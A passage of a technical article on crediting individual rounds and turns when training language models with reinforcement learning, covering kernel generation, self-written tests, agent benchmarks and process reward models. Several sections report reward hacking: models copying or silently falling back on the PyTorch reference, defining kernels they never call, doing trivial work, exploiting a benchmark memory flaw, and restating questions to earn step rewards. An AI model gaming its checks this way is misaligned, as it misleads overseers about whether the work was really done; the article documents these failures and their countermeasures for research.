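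Neither formula rewards the model for failing on purpose, because a better kernel in one round never lowers the reward for any round. SCoRe's bonus, by contrast, subtracts the first score from the second, so a worse first attempt can increase it.

However, the sum puts later rounds at a disadvantage when GRPO compares all four rounds with a single mean. If every kernel scored 1.3, round 1 would earn 2.11 and round 4 only 1.30, because no later rounds add to its reward. The mean would be 1.81, so training would make the last kernels less likely even though they were as good as the first. In long runs, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the last round and then in earlier ones. Baronio and colleagues attribute this to general instability and delayed it by limiting the size of updates. It is unclear whether the lower rewards in the last round contributed.

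### What multi-round training added

The researchers gave each model 16 trajectories of eight rounds per task and recorded the speed of its fastest correct kernel. If the model produced no correct kernel for a task, they recorded a speed of 0.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Mean speed relative to PyTorch | At least as fast as PyTorch | At least 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 | 43% | 20% |
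| Single-round training | 82% | 0.85 | 43% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 56% | 0.53 | 23% | 10% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | 21% | 13% |

Multi-round training produced larger speedups than single-round training, but it didn't help the model solve more tasks or match PyTorch more often. Some of the larger speedups were on a few tasks where the kernel was already fast, and the mean over 100 tasks is sensitive to such cases. When the researchers averaged over all 16 trajectories instead of taking the best, the gap narrowed to 0.40 for multi-round training against 0.35 for single-round training.

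Kevin's advantage also depends on having several rounds at test time. With 128 independent single attempts per task, the model trained on single attempts produced slightly faster kernels than Kevin (0.70 against 0.65). When the same 128 kernels were spread over 32 trajectories of four rounds, Kevin's were faster (1.02 against 0.81). All three models from the QwQ family did better when they used some of their attempts to revise earlier kernels.

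### Gaps in the tests

Running the kernels to score them did not stop the model from cheating. In early experiments with a smaller model of 7 billion parameters, many outputs called the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. Some copied it, and others contained a faulty kernel with an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. These outputs were correct and about as fast as PyTorch, so they scored about 1.3 even though they were useless as replacements.

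If the other 15 attempts at a task fail, GRPO gives a copy of the PyTorch program an advantage of +3.87. Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to the stronger QwQ-32B, which could write enough correct kernels to compete with the copies. They also gave a score of 0 to any program containing PyTorch's ready-made operations or certain commands that the tricks relied on. These filters are crude and could reject a legitimate program that uses the same commands.

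On tasks with several operations, QwQ-32B still rewrote only the ones that needed little compute and left the compute-intensive one to PyTorch, until the stricter filters prevented this.

The benchmark, KernelBench, also had a flaw. It ran the reference program just before the kernel, and the kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the reference's correct results still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could therefore pass. The researchers fixed this by running the kernel first. They also enlarged inputs that were so small that kernel launch time distorted the measurements. The measured speedups still apply only to the input sizes tested. *MusaCoder* (2026), on kernels for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads, describes broader correctness tests, with unusual array shapes, different number formats and extreme values.

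Banning certain commands doesn't ensure that a program uses its kernel. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe programs that include a kernel but never call it. Their evaluator records which kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none does. Training stalled after about 50 steps without this check. The share of programs that cheated on one set of KernelBench tasks fell from about 20% to 3% with the check in place.

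A model can write a kernel that runs but does very little of the work. In one case, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of GPU time, and PyTorch accounted for the rest. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. They added the kernel's share of total GPU time to the reward and discarded most training samples with a low share. The fraction of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch then rose substantially.

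They argue that the speed term keeps the model from gaming the new term with slow kernels, which take up more GPU time, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A correct kernel earns 1, plus its speedup, plus its share of GPU time. A kernel that halves the speed and takes 90% of the GPU time earns 2.4, while a trivial one that leaves the speed unchanged earns about 2. This may usefully push the model towards the operations that take the most time, but it also rewards slower programs.

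### Rewarding the tests as well as the code (ReVeal)

Kevin's evaluator depends on a reference program, and many programming tasks have none. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write their own tests. In each round, the model writes a program and then a set of test inputs with expected outputs. A Python interpreter runs the program on these tests, and the model reads the results before its next attempt. The process stops when the program passes or the model reaches the maximum number of rounds.

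The training problems come from programming competitions and include hidden tests and a correct solution. During training, the system uses this solution to discard any of the model's tests that have a wrong expected output. After training, it has no such solution and treats all the model's tests as valid.

ReVeal scores the two parts of a round separately. Let cⱼ be five times the share of hidden tests that the program in round j passes, and let vⱼ be the share of the model's own tests that the correct solution passes. The rewards are:

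- **First program:** g₁ = c₁
- **Later programs:** gⱼ = abs · cⱼ + imp · (cⱼ − cⱼ₋₁)
- **Tests in round j:** vⱼ + gⱼ₊₁, or only vⱼ if no program follows

The weights abs and imp determine how much absolute quality and improvement count. Jin and colleagues set abs to 0 and imp to 1. All parts of the trajectory also share an outcome reward, which is the final program's score plus 1 for correct formatting or minus 1 for incorrect formatting.

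Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests and the second 80%, and three of the four tests written in between are valid. The first program earns 2, the tests earn 0.75 + 2 = 2.75, and the second program earns 4 − 2 = 2, all before the outcome reward. The first program gets no share of the improvement, so a deliberately bad start brings no benefit. Programs also earn nothing for the quality of the tests that follow them, because otherwise the model could write trivial programs that are easy to test.

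Little in this design directly prevents trivial tests. An example copied from the problem statement is almost certainly valid and earns the full vⱼ of 1, while a difficult case risks having a wrong expected output. The main incentive to write harder tests is gⱼ₊₁, because a test that exposes a mistake can lead to a better program, and the improvement is worth up to 5 points. If a faulty program passes an easy test, the trajectory ends and the model misses that gain. But if the model is unlikely to repair the program anyway, it loses little by writing an easy test.

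The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training, but the model may have written better tests or merely easier ones. Jin and colleagues also report that, when its tests were valid, the model judged programs correctly more than 85% of the time. This is better evidence of test quality, since tests that pass every program would misjudge all the faulty ones. However, the accuracy figure doesn't show how many faulty programs passed. Rewarding the model for tests that catch known faulty programs would discourage easy tests more directly.

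After training, invalid tests can lead the model to break a correct program. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models wrong test results, and both open and commercial models changed correct programs to satisfy them. Adding such cases to training made the models more resistant. ReVeal seems to have avoided most of this damage, since at most 0.18% of correct programs became incorrect in the reported results.

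On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, ReVeal raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 26.6% to 38.0%. Training on single answers raised it to 33.9%, and ReVeal with only the outcome reward raised it to 37.5%. Most of the gain over single-answer training therefore came from writing, running and revising programs, and the separate rewards added only half a point. With only the outcome reward, however, the accuracy of first programs declined late in training and outputs grew longer, and the separate rewards prevented both problems.

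A version based on a stronger model kept improving well beyond the three rounds used in training. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% in the first round to 39.5% in the third and 42.4% by the nineteenth.

### Later results from 2026

Liu and colleagues also added the scores of later rounds to each round's own score, as Kevin does, but set γ to 1 so that later scores count in full. When they set γ to 0, so that each round kept only its own score, the first kernels became substantially worse. This supports Baronio and colleagues' decision to credit earlier rounds for later scores. Liu and colleagues also compared each round only with the same round in other trajectories, which removes the disadvantage for last rounds.

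They also left each sample out of the mean that serves as its baseline. This led to higher scores than the GRPO version, which stopped improving after about 200 steps. With 16 valid samples, however, the change only multiplies every advantage by 16/15. It matters more when few samples remain in later rounds, but the bias they identify seems too small to explain the whole difference in scores.

Kevin's speedups were measured against PyTorch without its optimising compiler, torch.compile, so they overstate the benefit for anyone who already uses the compiler. On tasks with several operations, the largest model in *Dr. Kernel*, with 14 billion parameters, produced kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch without the compiler in 25.6% of attempts, but at least 1.2 times as fast as torch.compile in only 1.9%.

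Developers have also moved away from Kevin's unlimited speed reward, under which one faulty measurement can dominate a group. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup and caps that too. It also adds a score that a small trained model computes from features such as memory access. This score could help with kernels that are hard to improve, but it gives the policy another evaluator to exploit. The abstract reports up to 3.32 times the speedup of CUDA Agent, a rival system, while the introduction reports up to 6 times, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

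Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, went further and gave up scores for individual rounds. Their model can take up to 150 rounds in training, choosing when to edit, test or measure its code, and gets one reward at the end:

- −1 for an incorrect kernel
- 1 for a correct one
- 2 if it also cuts the running time of ordinary PyTorch by more than 5%
- 3 if it does the same against torch.compile

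A kernel gets a reward of 3 whether it cuts running time by 6% or 60%. With this reward, the model beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% when the researchers rewarded speedup directly. The evaluation files are locked, so the model can't edit them.

Credit assignment still matters in this system, but Dai and colleagues leave it to PPO's reward-predicting model. When they skipped the preparatory training of that model, trajectories grew very long, and the system beat torch.compile on only 50.9% of tasks before training collapsed. CUDA Agent had 6,000 training tasks and a much larger base model than Kevin, so the two results don't show which reward scheme is better.

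Slow training is another reason to reconsider Kevin's method. According to *LEAP* (2026), compiling and running kernels in every round is so slow that large-scale training is nearly impractical. In *COBALT*, Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for multi-round training on ordinary programming problems. They collect trajectories once, cut them off after different rounds, and train the model to write only the next program. The model is rewarded only for that program's own score, the scheme that Baronio and colleagues rejected. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose by 9.0 points for one model and 6.2 for another, at least matching two methods that generated whole trajectories throughout training.

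Chen and colleagues justify this with a property called one-step recoverability. A bad program loses at most the reward for its own round, because an ideal model could still write a correct one in the next. Real models can't always do so, and the researchers kept only trajectories in which the original model had written at least one correct program. The assumption is more plausible for tasks with a definite finish. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), for example, a trajectory ends as soon as a program passes its tests. A fast kernel may take several rounds of partial progress, which would explain why removing later credit hurt *Dr. Kernel* but not *COBALT*. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so that explanation still needs a direct test.

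## Crediting single turns of tool-using agents (GiGPO and its successors)

Kevin's evaluator could compile and time a kernel after every round, but language-model agents seldom get a score that often. An agent acts in an environment such as a website or a simulated house. In each round, or turn, it takes an action, such as clicking a link or opening a cupboard, and reads the result. At the end, a program checks whether the agent bought the right product or put the apple in the fridge.

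### One score for fifty turns

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which one attempt can run to 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens. Zhang's survey of credit assignment cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit of information about all of an attempt's turns.

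GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so an agent that opens nine wrong cupboards before it finds the apple becomes more likely to repeat all ten openings. Comparing the same turn number across attempts helps little, because by turn 20 the agent may be in the kitchen with the apple in one attempt and in the bedroom with nothing in another.

The most direct remedy would be to return to each state, try a different action there, and finish the task. For eight trajectories of 50 turns, testing one alternative at every turn would take 400 more runs. Feng and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they looked for comparisons in the trajectories they already had.

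### How GiGPO works

Their method, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization or GiGPO, relies on the fact that agents often come back to the same page or room, either within one attempt or across several attempts at the same task. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times (eight in the experiments) from the same starting state.
2. Each trajectory receives an advantage based on its total reward, as in GRPO.
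3. A program searches the finished trajectories for identical environment states and groups the actions that the agent took in each one.
4. The program scores each action by the rewards that followed it, discounted for delay, and subtracts the group's mean. The result is the action's local advantage.
5. The program adds the local advantage to the trajectory's advantage.

The discounted score is the same sum that Kevin's developers used, with a discount factor γ. An action's total advantage is

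A = A(trajectory) + ω · A(local)

where ω is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1. They tested one version that divides both advantages by the group's standard deviation and one that doesn't.

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular shirt. Four attempts start with the same search and reach the same results page at turn 2. In trajectory A, the agent opens the wrong shirt, goes back, opens the right one and buys it at turn 5. In D, it opens the right shirt immediately and buys it at turn 3. In B and C, it goes to the next page of results and eventually buys the wrong item. The table shows the five actions taken on the first results page, with γ = 0.9 and no division by the standard deviation.

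| Trajectory and turn | Action | Discounted return | Local advantage | Trajectory advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 2 | opens the wrong shirt | 0.729 | +0.22 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| A, turn 4 | opens the right shirt | 0.9 | +0.39 | +0.5 | +0.89 |
| B, turn 2 | next page | 0 | −0.51 | −0.5 | −1.01 |
| C, turn 2 | next page | 0 | −0.51 | −0.5 | −1.01 |
| D, turn 2 | opens the right shirt | 0.9 | +0.39 | +0.5 | +0.89 |

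The wrong shirt's return is 0.729 (0.9³) because the reward arrives three turns later, and the mean of the five returns is 0.506. GiGPO ranks the right shirt first, the wrong shirt second and the next page last. But the wrong click gets a positive total, larger than the +0.5 it would get from the trajectory alone, because its return is above the mean, which the two failures lower. Going back from the wrong shirt was arguably the best decision in trajectory A. However, no other attempt visited that shirt's page, so GiGPO has nothing to compare this action with, and its total stays at +0.5.

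The ranking becomes more useful as the policy improves. Suppose B and C now follow the same route as D, while A still takes its detour. All four attempts succeed, so their trajectory advantages are zero and GRPO provides no learning signal. On the results page, A's wrong click has a return of 0.729 and the other four clicks have returns of 0.9. The wrong click gets an advantage of −0.14 and the others get +0.03, so GiGPO still favours the quicker route. When every attempt fails, every return is zero, so GiGPO provides no signal either.

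In that second case, the whole difference comes from the discount. Necessary actions that take time, such as opening a product's page to check its size before choosing another, also lose credit.

On ALFWorld, GiGPO without the division raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 86.1%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products, it reached 67.4%, compared with 56.8%. For the 7B model, the gains over GRPO were 12.6 points on ALFWorld and 9.1 on WebShop. Removing either the local or the trajectory advantage lowered success substantially. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds per training iteration, roughly 0.15% of the total of about 363 seconds.

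Repeated states were common in these experiments. Early in training, more than a fifth of the groups contained at least ten actions, because an unskilled agent often returns to the same states or repeats invalid commands. Later, most groups contained six to eight, about one action from each attempt.

### States that never recur (ProxMO)

Exact matching fails when two descriptions of a room differ by a single word. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* that 30% to 36% of turns on ALFWorld had no match and therefore no local advantage. Their method, ProxMO, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It compares an action's return with a weighted average of the returns at the same turn number in all attempts at the task. States that share more wording get more weight, and rare words count for more.

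In the formula, each weight is proportional to exp(similarity / 0.1), where identical states have a similarity of 1. As written, the average also includes the action's own return. With eight attempts, if the other seven states each have a similarity of 0.8, the action's own return makes up about half of its baseline, so the local advantage is about half the difference between its return and the average of the others. At a similarity of 0.5, its own return makes up over 95% of the baseline, and the local advantage nearly vanishes. ProxMO therefore helps with near matches, but an action taken in a state unlike any other still gets almost no local credit.

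Fang and colleagues report that ProxMO's success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop are 1.7 to 5.4 points higher than GiGPO's. ProxMO also increases the reward for success on hard tasks and reduces the penalty for failure on easy ones. With the published settings, this second change alters an advantage by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues still report that removing it lowers success in every ALFWorld task category, which seems a large effect for such a small adjustment. Some of the measured differences may come from variation between training runs.

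### A critic that knows the answer (SWEET-RL)

Similarity helps little when the agent talks to a person, because two conversations rarely reach the same state. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic, a second model that estimates how much each turn helps. The critic receives information the agent doesn't have, such as the reference solution.

They built a benchmark called ColBench for this purpose. In its programming tasks, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and can ask up to ten rounds of questions before submitting its code. Another language model plays the human and answers from the reference code, which the agent cannot see. The agent then earns 1 or 0 based on ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the agent writes a web page, and the simulated human describes how it differs from a target page.

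Suppose the agent asks what the function should return for an empty list. The conversation alone doesn't show whether this question is useful, but a critic with the reference code can check whether the code treats empty lists specially. This critic would also score a lucky guess highly, but the same guess would be wrong on other tasks, so the credit should roughly average out.

The critic learns from pairs of trajectories on the same task, one better than the other, without labels for individual turns. It is trained to give the turns of the better trajectory a higher total score. Zhou and colleagues calculate each turn's score from the probabilities that the critic assigns to the agent's words, averaged over the turn. This keeps the scoring task close to predicting text, which language models already do well. In their tests, a critic with a newly added output for predicting rewards generalised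 less well. The agent then trains on the critic's scores as turn-level rewards.

SWEET-RL improved success rates on the programming tasks and win rates on the design tasks by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. With it, Llama-3.1-8B matched or exceeded GPT-4o, which was much stronger before training. The method needs a reference solution for every training task but not after training. It trained on about 15,000 stored conversations for programming and 6,000 for design, which avoids collecting new ones as the agent changes.

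### A judge for every turn (TARL)

TARL has an LLM judge score each turn. Rewards from a judge require neither repeated states nor a reference solution, so they suit a wide range of tasks, but the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea, though not TARL itself. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate each action from 0 to 10 and used the ratings as rewards. The judge received the task, the history and the number of turns left. Its instructions allowed full credit for necessary intermediate actions and warned against rewarding redundant ones.

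Even this strong judge didn't provide consistently good scores across tasks. It had particular trouble with BFCL, a benchmark in which agents complete requests by calling software functions. The judge rated each action before the agent carried it out, so it had to predict the result. A judge that could see the result might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Learned values for turns and tokens (VETTA)

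A critic can also learn to predict the final reward from the situation before each turn, without access to a solution. If it predicts a 40% chance of success before a search and 70% after it, the search gets a credit of about 0.3. Unlike GiGPO, this works when no other attempt has reached the same page, but only if the predictions are accurate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, used such predictions both for whole turns and for the tokens within them. At each level, the basic credit is

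δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the immediate reward and V is the critic's prediction. The advantage also includes a share of the credits that follow, so a turn can benefit from later progress.

The two advantages partly measure the same thing, and adding them directly would count it twice. VETTA therefore subtracts the average token advantage within each turn before adding them:

A = A(turn) + α · (A(token) − mean token advantage in that turn)

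Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.6 and its three tokens have advantages of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, with a mean of +0.2. With α = 1, the tokens receive +0.9, +0.3 and +0.6. These still average to the turn's advantage of +0.6, so the token advantages only distribute credit within the turn.

The next table lists success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop. The first two rows come from Feng and colleagues, who introduced GiGPO, and the third and fourth come from Fang and colleagues.

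| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, later runs | 85.2% | 62.3% | 89.5% | 74.8% |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 67.1% | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| VETTA | 91.9% | 73.8% | 95.5% | 76.0% |

VETTA clearly beats the original GiGPO figures with the smaller model, but leads by only 0.8 points on WebShop with the larger one. Chen and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO results in these comparisons from the GiGPO paper. They tested each trained model with three random seeds, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The two sets of GiGPO runs differ by 5.1 points on WebShop with the smaller model, about as much as many of the reported improvements.

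The VETTA paper also reports its own runs of the competing methods on two other benchmarks. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, VETTA solved 84.9% of the tasks with sparse rewards. Turn-PPO, which uses only turn-level values, solved 78.1%, GiGPO 63.8% and GRPO 28.7%. With more frequent rewards, GiGPO fell to 47.7%, below GRPO's 60.9%, while VETTA solved 80.7%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, VETTA succeeded on 52.2% of tasks and Turn-PPO on 50.7%.

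Subtracting the average token advantage seems to matter. On WebShop with the smaller model, the full method reached 72.8%, while adding the two advantages directly reached only 55.0%. Using only the turn advantage gave 59.8%, or 68.0% when the critic also learned only turn-level values. Repeated training runs would be useful because the results differ so much between similar designs.

VETTA builds its critic from only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. This cut the critic's computation time by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and led to higher success rates than using the full critic.

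### What a log can't settle

GiGPO, SWEET-RL and VETTA all improve final success rates, but this doesn't show that they credit individual turns correctly. Zhang defines a turn's contribution as the difference in expected final reward between the chosen action and an alternative, when both start from the same state and everything afterwards follows the same rules. The result depends on the alternative, so a click may look valuable compared with doing nothing but worthless compared with the policy's usual click.

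Zhang's first result is that restoring the same state, taking each action and comparing the final rewards gives an unbiased estimate of this difference. The state includes anything hidden that affects the outcome. Feeding an old conversation back to the model doesn't restore a website's database or the contents of a shopping basket.

The survey audits which difficulties the methods in 42 papers address. Thirty-two address weak local verifiability, the lack of a dependable way to check an intermediate action. Nineteen address the difficulty of replaying a situation exactly, and only ten address information missing from the record. Zhang warns that the 42 papers are not a random sample, so the counts describe these papers rather than the whole field.

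Missing information can be a worse problem than noisy credit. Zhang also shows that a text log may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt, however many trajectories it contains. Zhang proves this by constructing two worlds that produce identical logs but in which the same action has opposite effects.

Suppose an agent sees screenshots of a shop, but the log keeps only the text. The agent refreshes the page when the screenshot shows that it is out of date, which happens on half of its visits, and otherwise leaves it alone. Every purchase succeeds. The log shows the same text before each decision, a refresh half the time, and a reward of 1 every time. Both worlds in the table are consistent with this log.

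| | Out-of-date page, agent refreshes | Current page, agent doesn't refresh | Average effect of refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | succeeds, but would have failed without a refresh | succeeds, and would also have succeeded with one | (1 + 0) / 2 = +½ |
| World 2 | succeeds, and would also have succeeded without a refresh | succeeds, but would have failed with one | (0 − 1) / 2 = −½ |

In the first world, refreshing an out-of-date page allows a purchase that would otherwise fail. In the second, refreshing doesn't help with out-of-date pages and would make purchases from current ones fail, perhaps by emptying the basket. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which the log doesn't record. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because both worlds would still produce the same log.

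The proof depends on the policy acting on information missing from the log. Ordinary training is safer if the log includes everything the policy received. Actions taken after the same full input then differ only through random sampling, so a hidden fact can't have influenced the choice, and comparing many samples is fair.

GiGPO loses part of this protection because it matches only the current state and ignores the rest of the history. In the shirt example, the agent at turn 4 of trajectory A has already seen that one shirt is wrong, so its later success may partly reflect that knowledge rather than the quality of its next click. Critics and judges can use the full history, but Zhang treats their scores as predictions until someone compares them with what happens when an agent continues from the same state.

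### What multi-turn training improves

Zhu and colleagues examined whether training on final results improves individual turns. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, and compared them with the untrained versions. Their main tasks were DeepCoder-MT (revising programs after seeing test results), FrozenLake (finding a way across a grid), BFCL, and InterCode-SQL (querying databases).

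The trained models solved more tasks than the untrained ones, even when both had up to 128 attempts at each task. In earlier work on single-answer training, the untrained model could catch up if it had enough attempts. The trained models' advantage depended on having enough turns, however. On DeepCoder-MT, with eight attempts per problem and up to ten turns per attempt, the smaller trained model solved 59.0% of the problems and the untrained one 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved only 29.2% and the untrained one 34.0%. Every problem can in principle be solved in one turn, so a lack of time doesn't explain why the trained model fell behind.

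To compare single turns, Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate states from both versions of the smaller model. They sampled 16 actions from each version in every state and averaged their quality. For DeepCoder-MT, quality was the share of tests that the next program passed. For FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of states on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. Its average quality was no higher than the untrained model's. It did somewhat worse early in a trajectory and better later.

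The result changed when the researchers introduced a mistake before the trained model acted. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from its goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better action in 65.7% of states on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
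|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, task completed after an introduced error | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, task completed after an introduced error | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| BFCL, failed function call corrected on the next turn | 27.2% | 41.4% |

The same pattern appeared during training on DeepCoder-MT. The average reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average score for single turns, measured on a fixed set of 512 states, fell by 0.097. A rising trajectory reward therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the quality of individual actions.

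The reward itself is a likely explanation. An outcome reward is the same whether the model succeeds on the first turn or the tenth, so a mistake isn't penalized if the model repairs it in time. SCoRe deliberately trains the model to repair its mistakes. In an agent, the same skill can compensate for careless early actions, which is a problem if the agent has few turns or if an action, such as a payment or a deletion, can't be undone.

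The DeepCoder-MT measure may exaggerate the decline, though. It scores each program only by the tests it passes immediately, so a rough draft that produces useful feedback counts as a bad turn, even though writing one may be sensible when ten turns are available. The FrozenLake measure accounts for later moves and leads to the same conclusion, but it assumes those moves are perfect, and neither model can play perfectly.

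Zhu and colleagues also suggest how a model can complete more tasks without choosing better single actions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But it assigned the trained model's whole successful trajectories a far lower probability than the trained model did. Training may therefore have made the model better at stringing together actions that were already plausible. The evidence is only suggestive, because the trajectory probabilities include the model's written reasoning and the single-action probabilities don't, so some of the difference could come from changes in how the model reasons.

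### When better turn scores help

If poor credit assignment causes the problem, accurate scores for each turn should reduce it. On FrozenLake, training on the exact values of the moves made performance much more stable when the agent had fewer turns, and so did GiGPO. With a quarter of the full budget of 70 turns, the smaller model succeeded on 38.4% of tasks after GiGPO and 38.5% after PPO, compared with 30.3% before training and 28.7% after GRPO. GiGPO also improved single moves, both in ordinary states and after errors.

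BFCL has no exact scores for single actions. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO reached 3.4% and PPO 4.2%, while the untrained model reached 3.0% and GRPO 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither GiGPO nor PPO solved the problem of tight budgets on BFCL. On DeepCoder-MT, GiGPO-trained models rarely encountered matching states, and their single turns were again no better than the untrained model's.

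GiGPO also performed worse overall than in its original tests. With the larger model and the full number of turns, it scored 1.5 to 7.8 points below GRPO on all four tasks. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues matched states only if the agent also had the same number of turns left, which rules out comparisons between repeated visits within one attempt. In the shirt example, the two visits in trajectory A would no longer belong to the same group.

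### Varying the number of turns (BudgetMix)

Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix, a remedy that varies the agent's turn limit during training and needs no scores for single turns. For each group of attempts, it randomly picks a limit of 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the full turn budget. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns receives no reward. The rest of the training stays the same, so BudgetMix works with GRPO, GiGPO or PPO.

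On DeepCoder-MT, where the full budget is ten turns, the model has to solve the problem in a single turn in one group out of ten. In those groups, a careless first program earns no reward. Groups with more turns still let the model practise repairing mistakes. The outcome reward therefore favours better individual actions without an evaluator judging each one.

The table shows the results for the smaller model with GRPO. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

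| Task and budget | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, full | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT, full | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL, full | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL, quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| InterCode-SQL, full | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

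Across both model sizes and all three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points when agents were limited to a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points with half and 4.0 points with three quarters. Some improvement under tight limits is unsurprising, since the other models had never trained under them. With the full budget, success rose slightly on average and never fell by more than 0.3 points. This result is more informative, because training on short attempts could have weakened performance on long ones.

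BudgetMix also kept the quality of single turns stable or improved it slightly during training. On FrozenLake, the average score for single moves ended about 0.1 higher than with ordinary training. The method still gives every turn in a GRPO trajectory the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which action caused a failure. And an agent that has learned to be careful when turns are scarce may still be careless when it has plenty, even if an action can't be undone.

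## Scoring each reasoning step with a trained model

A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step in a round, which can contain dozens of them. In principle, this lets training penalise the step where a solution went wrong without penalising the sound ones. However, policies have often learned to write steps that score well but do not help solve the problem.

### Where the step labels come from

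The most direct way to train a PRM is to have people label each step of many solutions as right or wrong. PRM800K, a public dataset from 2023, contains about 800,000 such labels. Human labels are expensive, so later projects estimated them by sampling. A model finishes a solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the known answer becomes that step's label.

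On the train question, if 7 of 8 continuations from the third step reach 215, that step scores 0.875. The fourth step contains the wrong total. Most continuations keep the error, but if 2 of 8 correct it, the fourth step scores 0.25.

A human annotator would mark the fourth step wrong. The sampled score also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger model would recover more often and the same mistake would score higher. The score is also noisy. With eight continuations per step, a step whose true chance of success is 0.25 gets a label of 0 about one time in ten. Labelling a ten-step solution this way already takes 80 continuations.

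### Value and progress

The sampled label estimates a step's value, the chance of success once the model has taken the step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that a PRM should instead reward progress, the change in value, much as VETTA does for whole turns. The faulty fourth step on the train question has a value of 0.25 but progress of 0.25 − 0.875 = −0.625.

A step's value also depends on the chance of success before it. Suppose one step lowers that chance from 55% to 50%, while a step in another solution raises it from 20% to 40%. The first step has the higher value, although only the second improved the chance of success.

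Rewarding value directly can ruin training. A strong model can solve many problems from almost any starting point, so a step that only restates the question may have a value of 0.9. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by their value under a strong model, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A restatement makes no progress, so it earns no progress reward.

The measurement depends on the model that finishes the solutions, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. They show that using the policy as its own prover doesn't help, because ordinary training already compares each step with the policy's average result from the same position. A very weak or very strong prover also measures little progress, because it fails or succeeds from any position and a single step barely changes its success rate.

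One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let it make K attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If a step raises p from 0.2 to 0.3, its progress is 0.10 with K = 1. With K = 4, the chance of success rises from 0.59 to 0.76, so the step's progress is 0.17. With K = 32, both chances exceed 0.999 and the progress almost disappears. In experiments on searching for solutions, K = 4 worked best.

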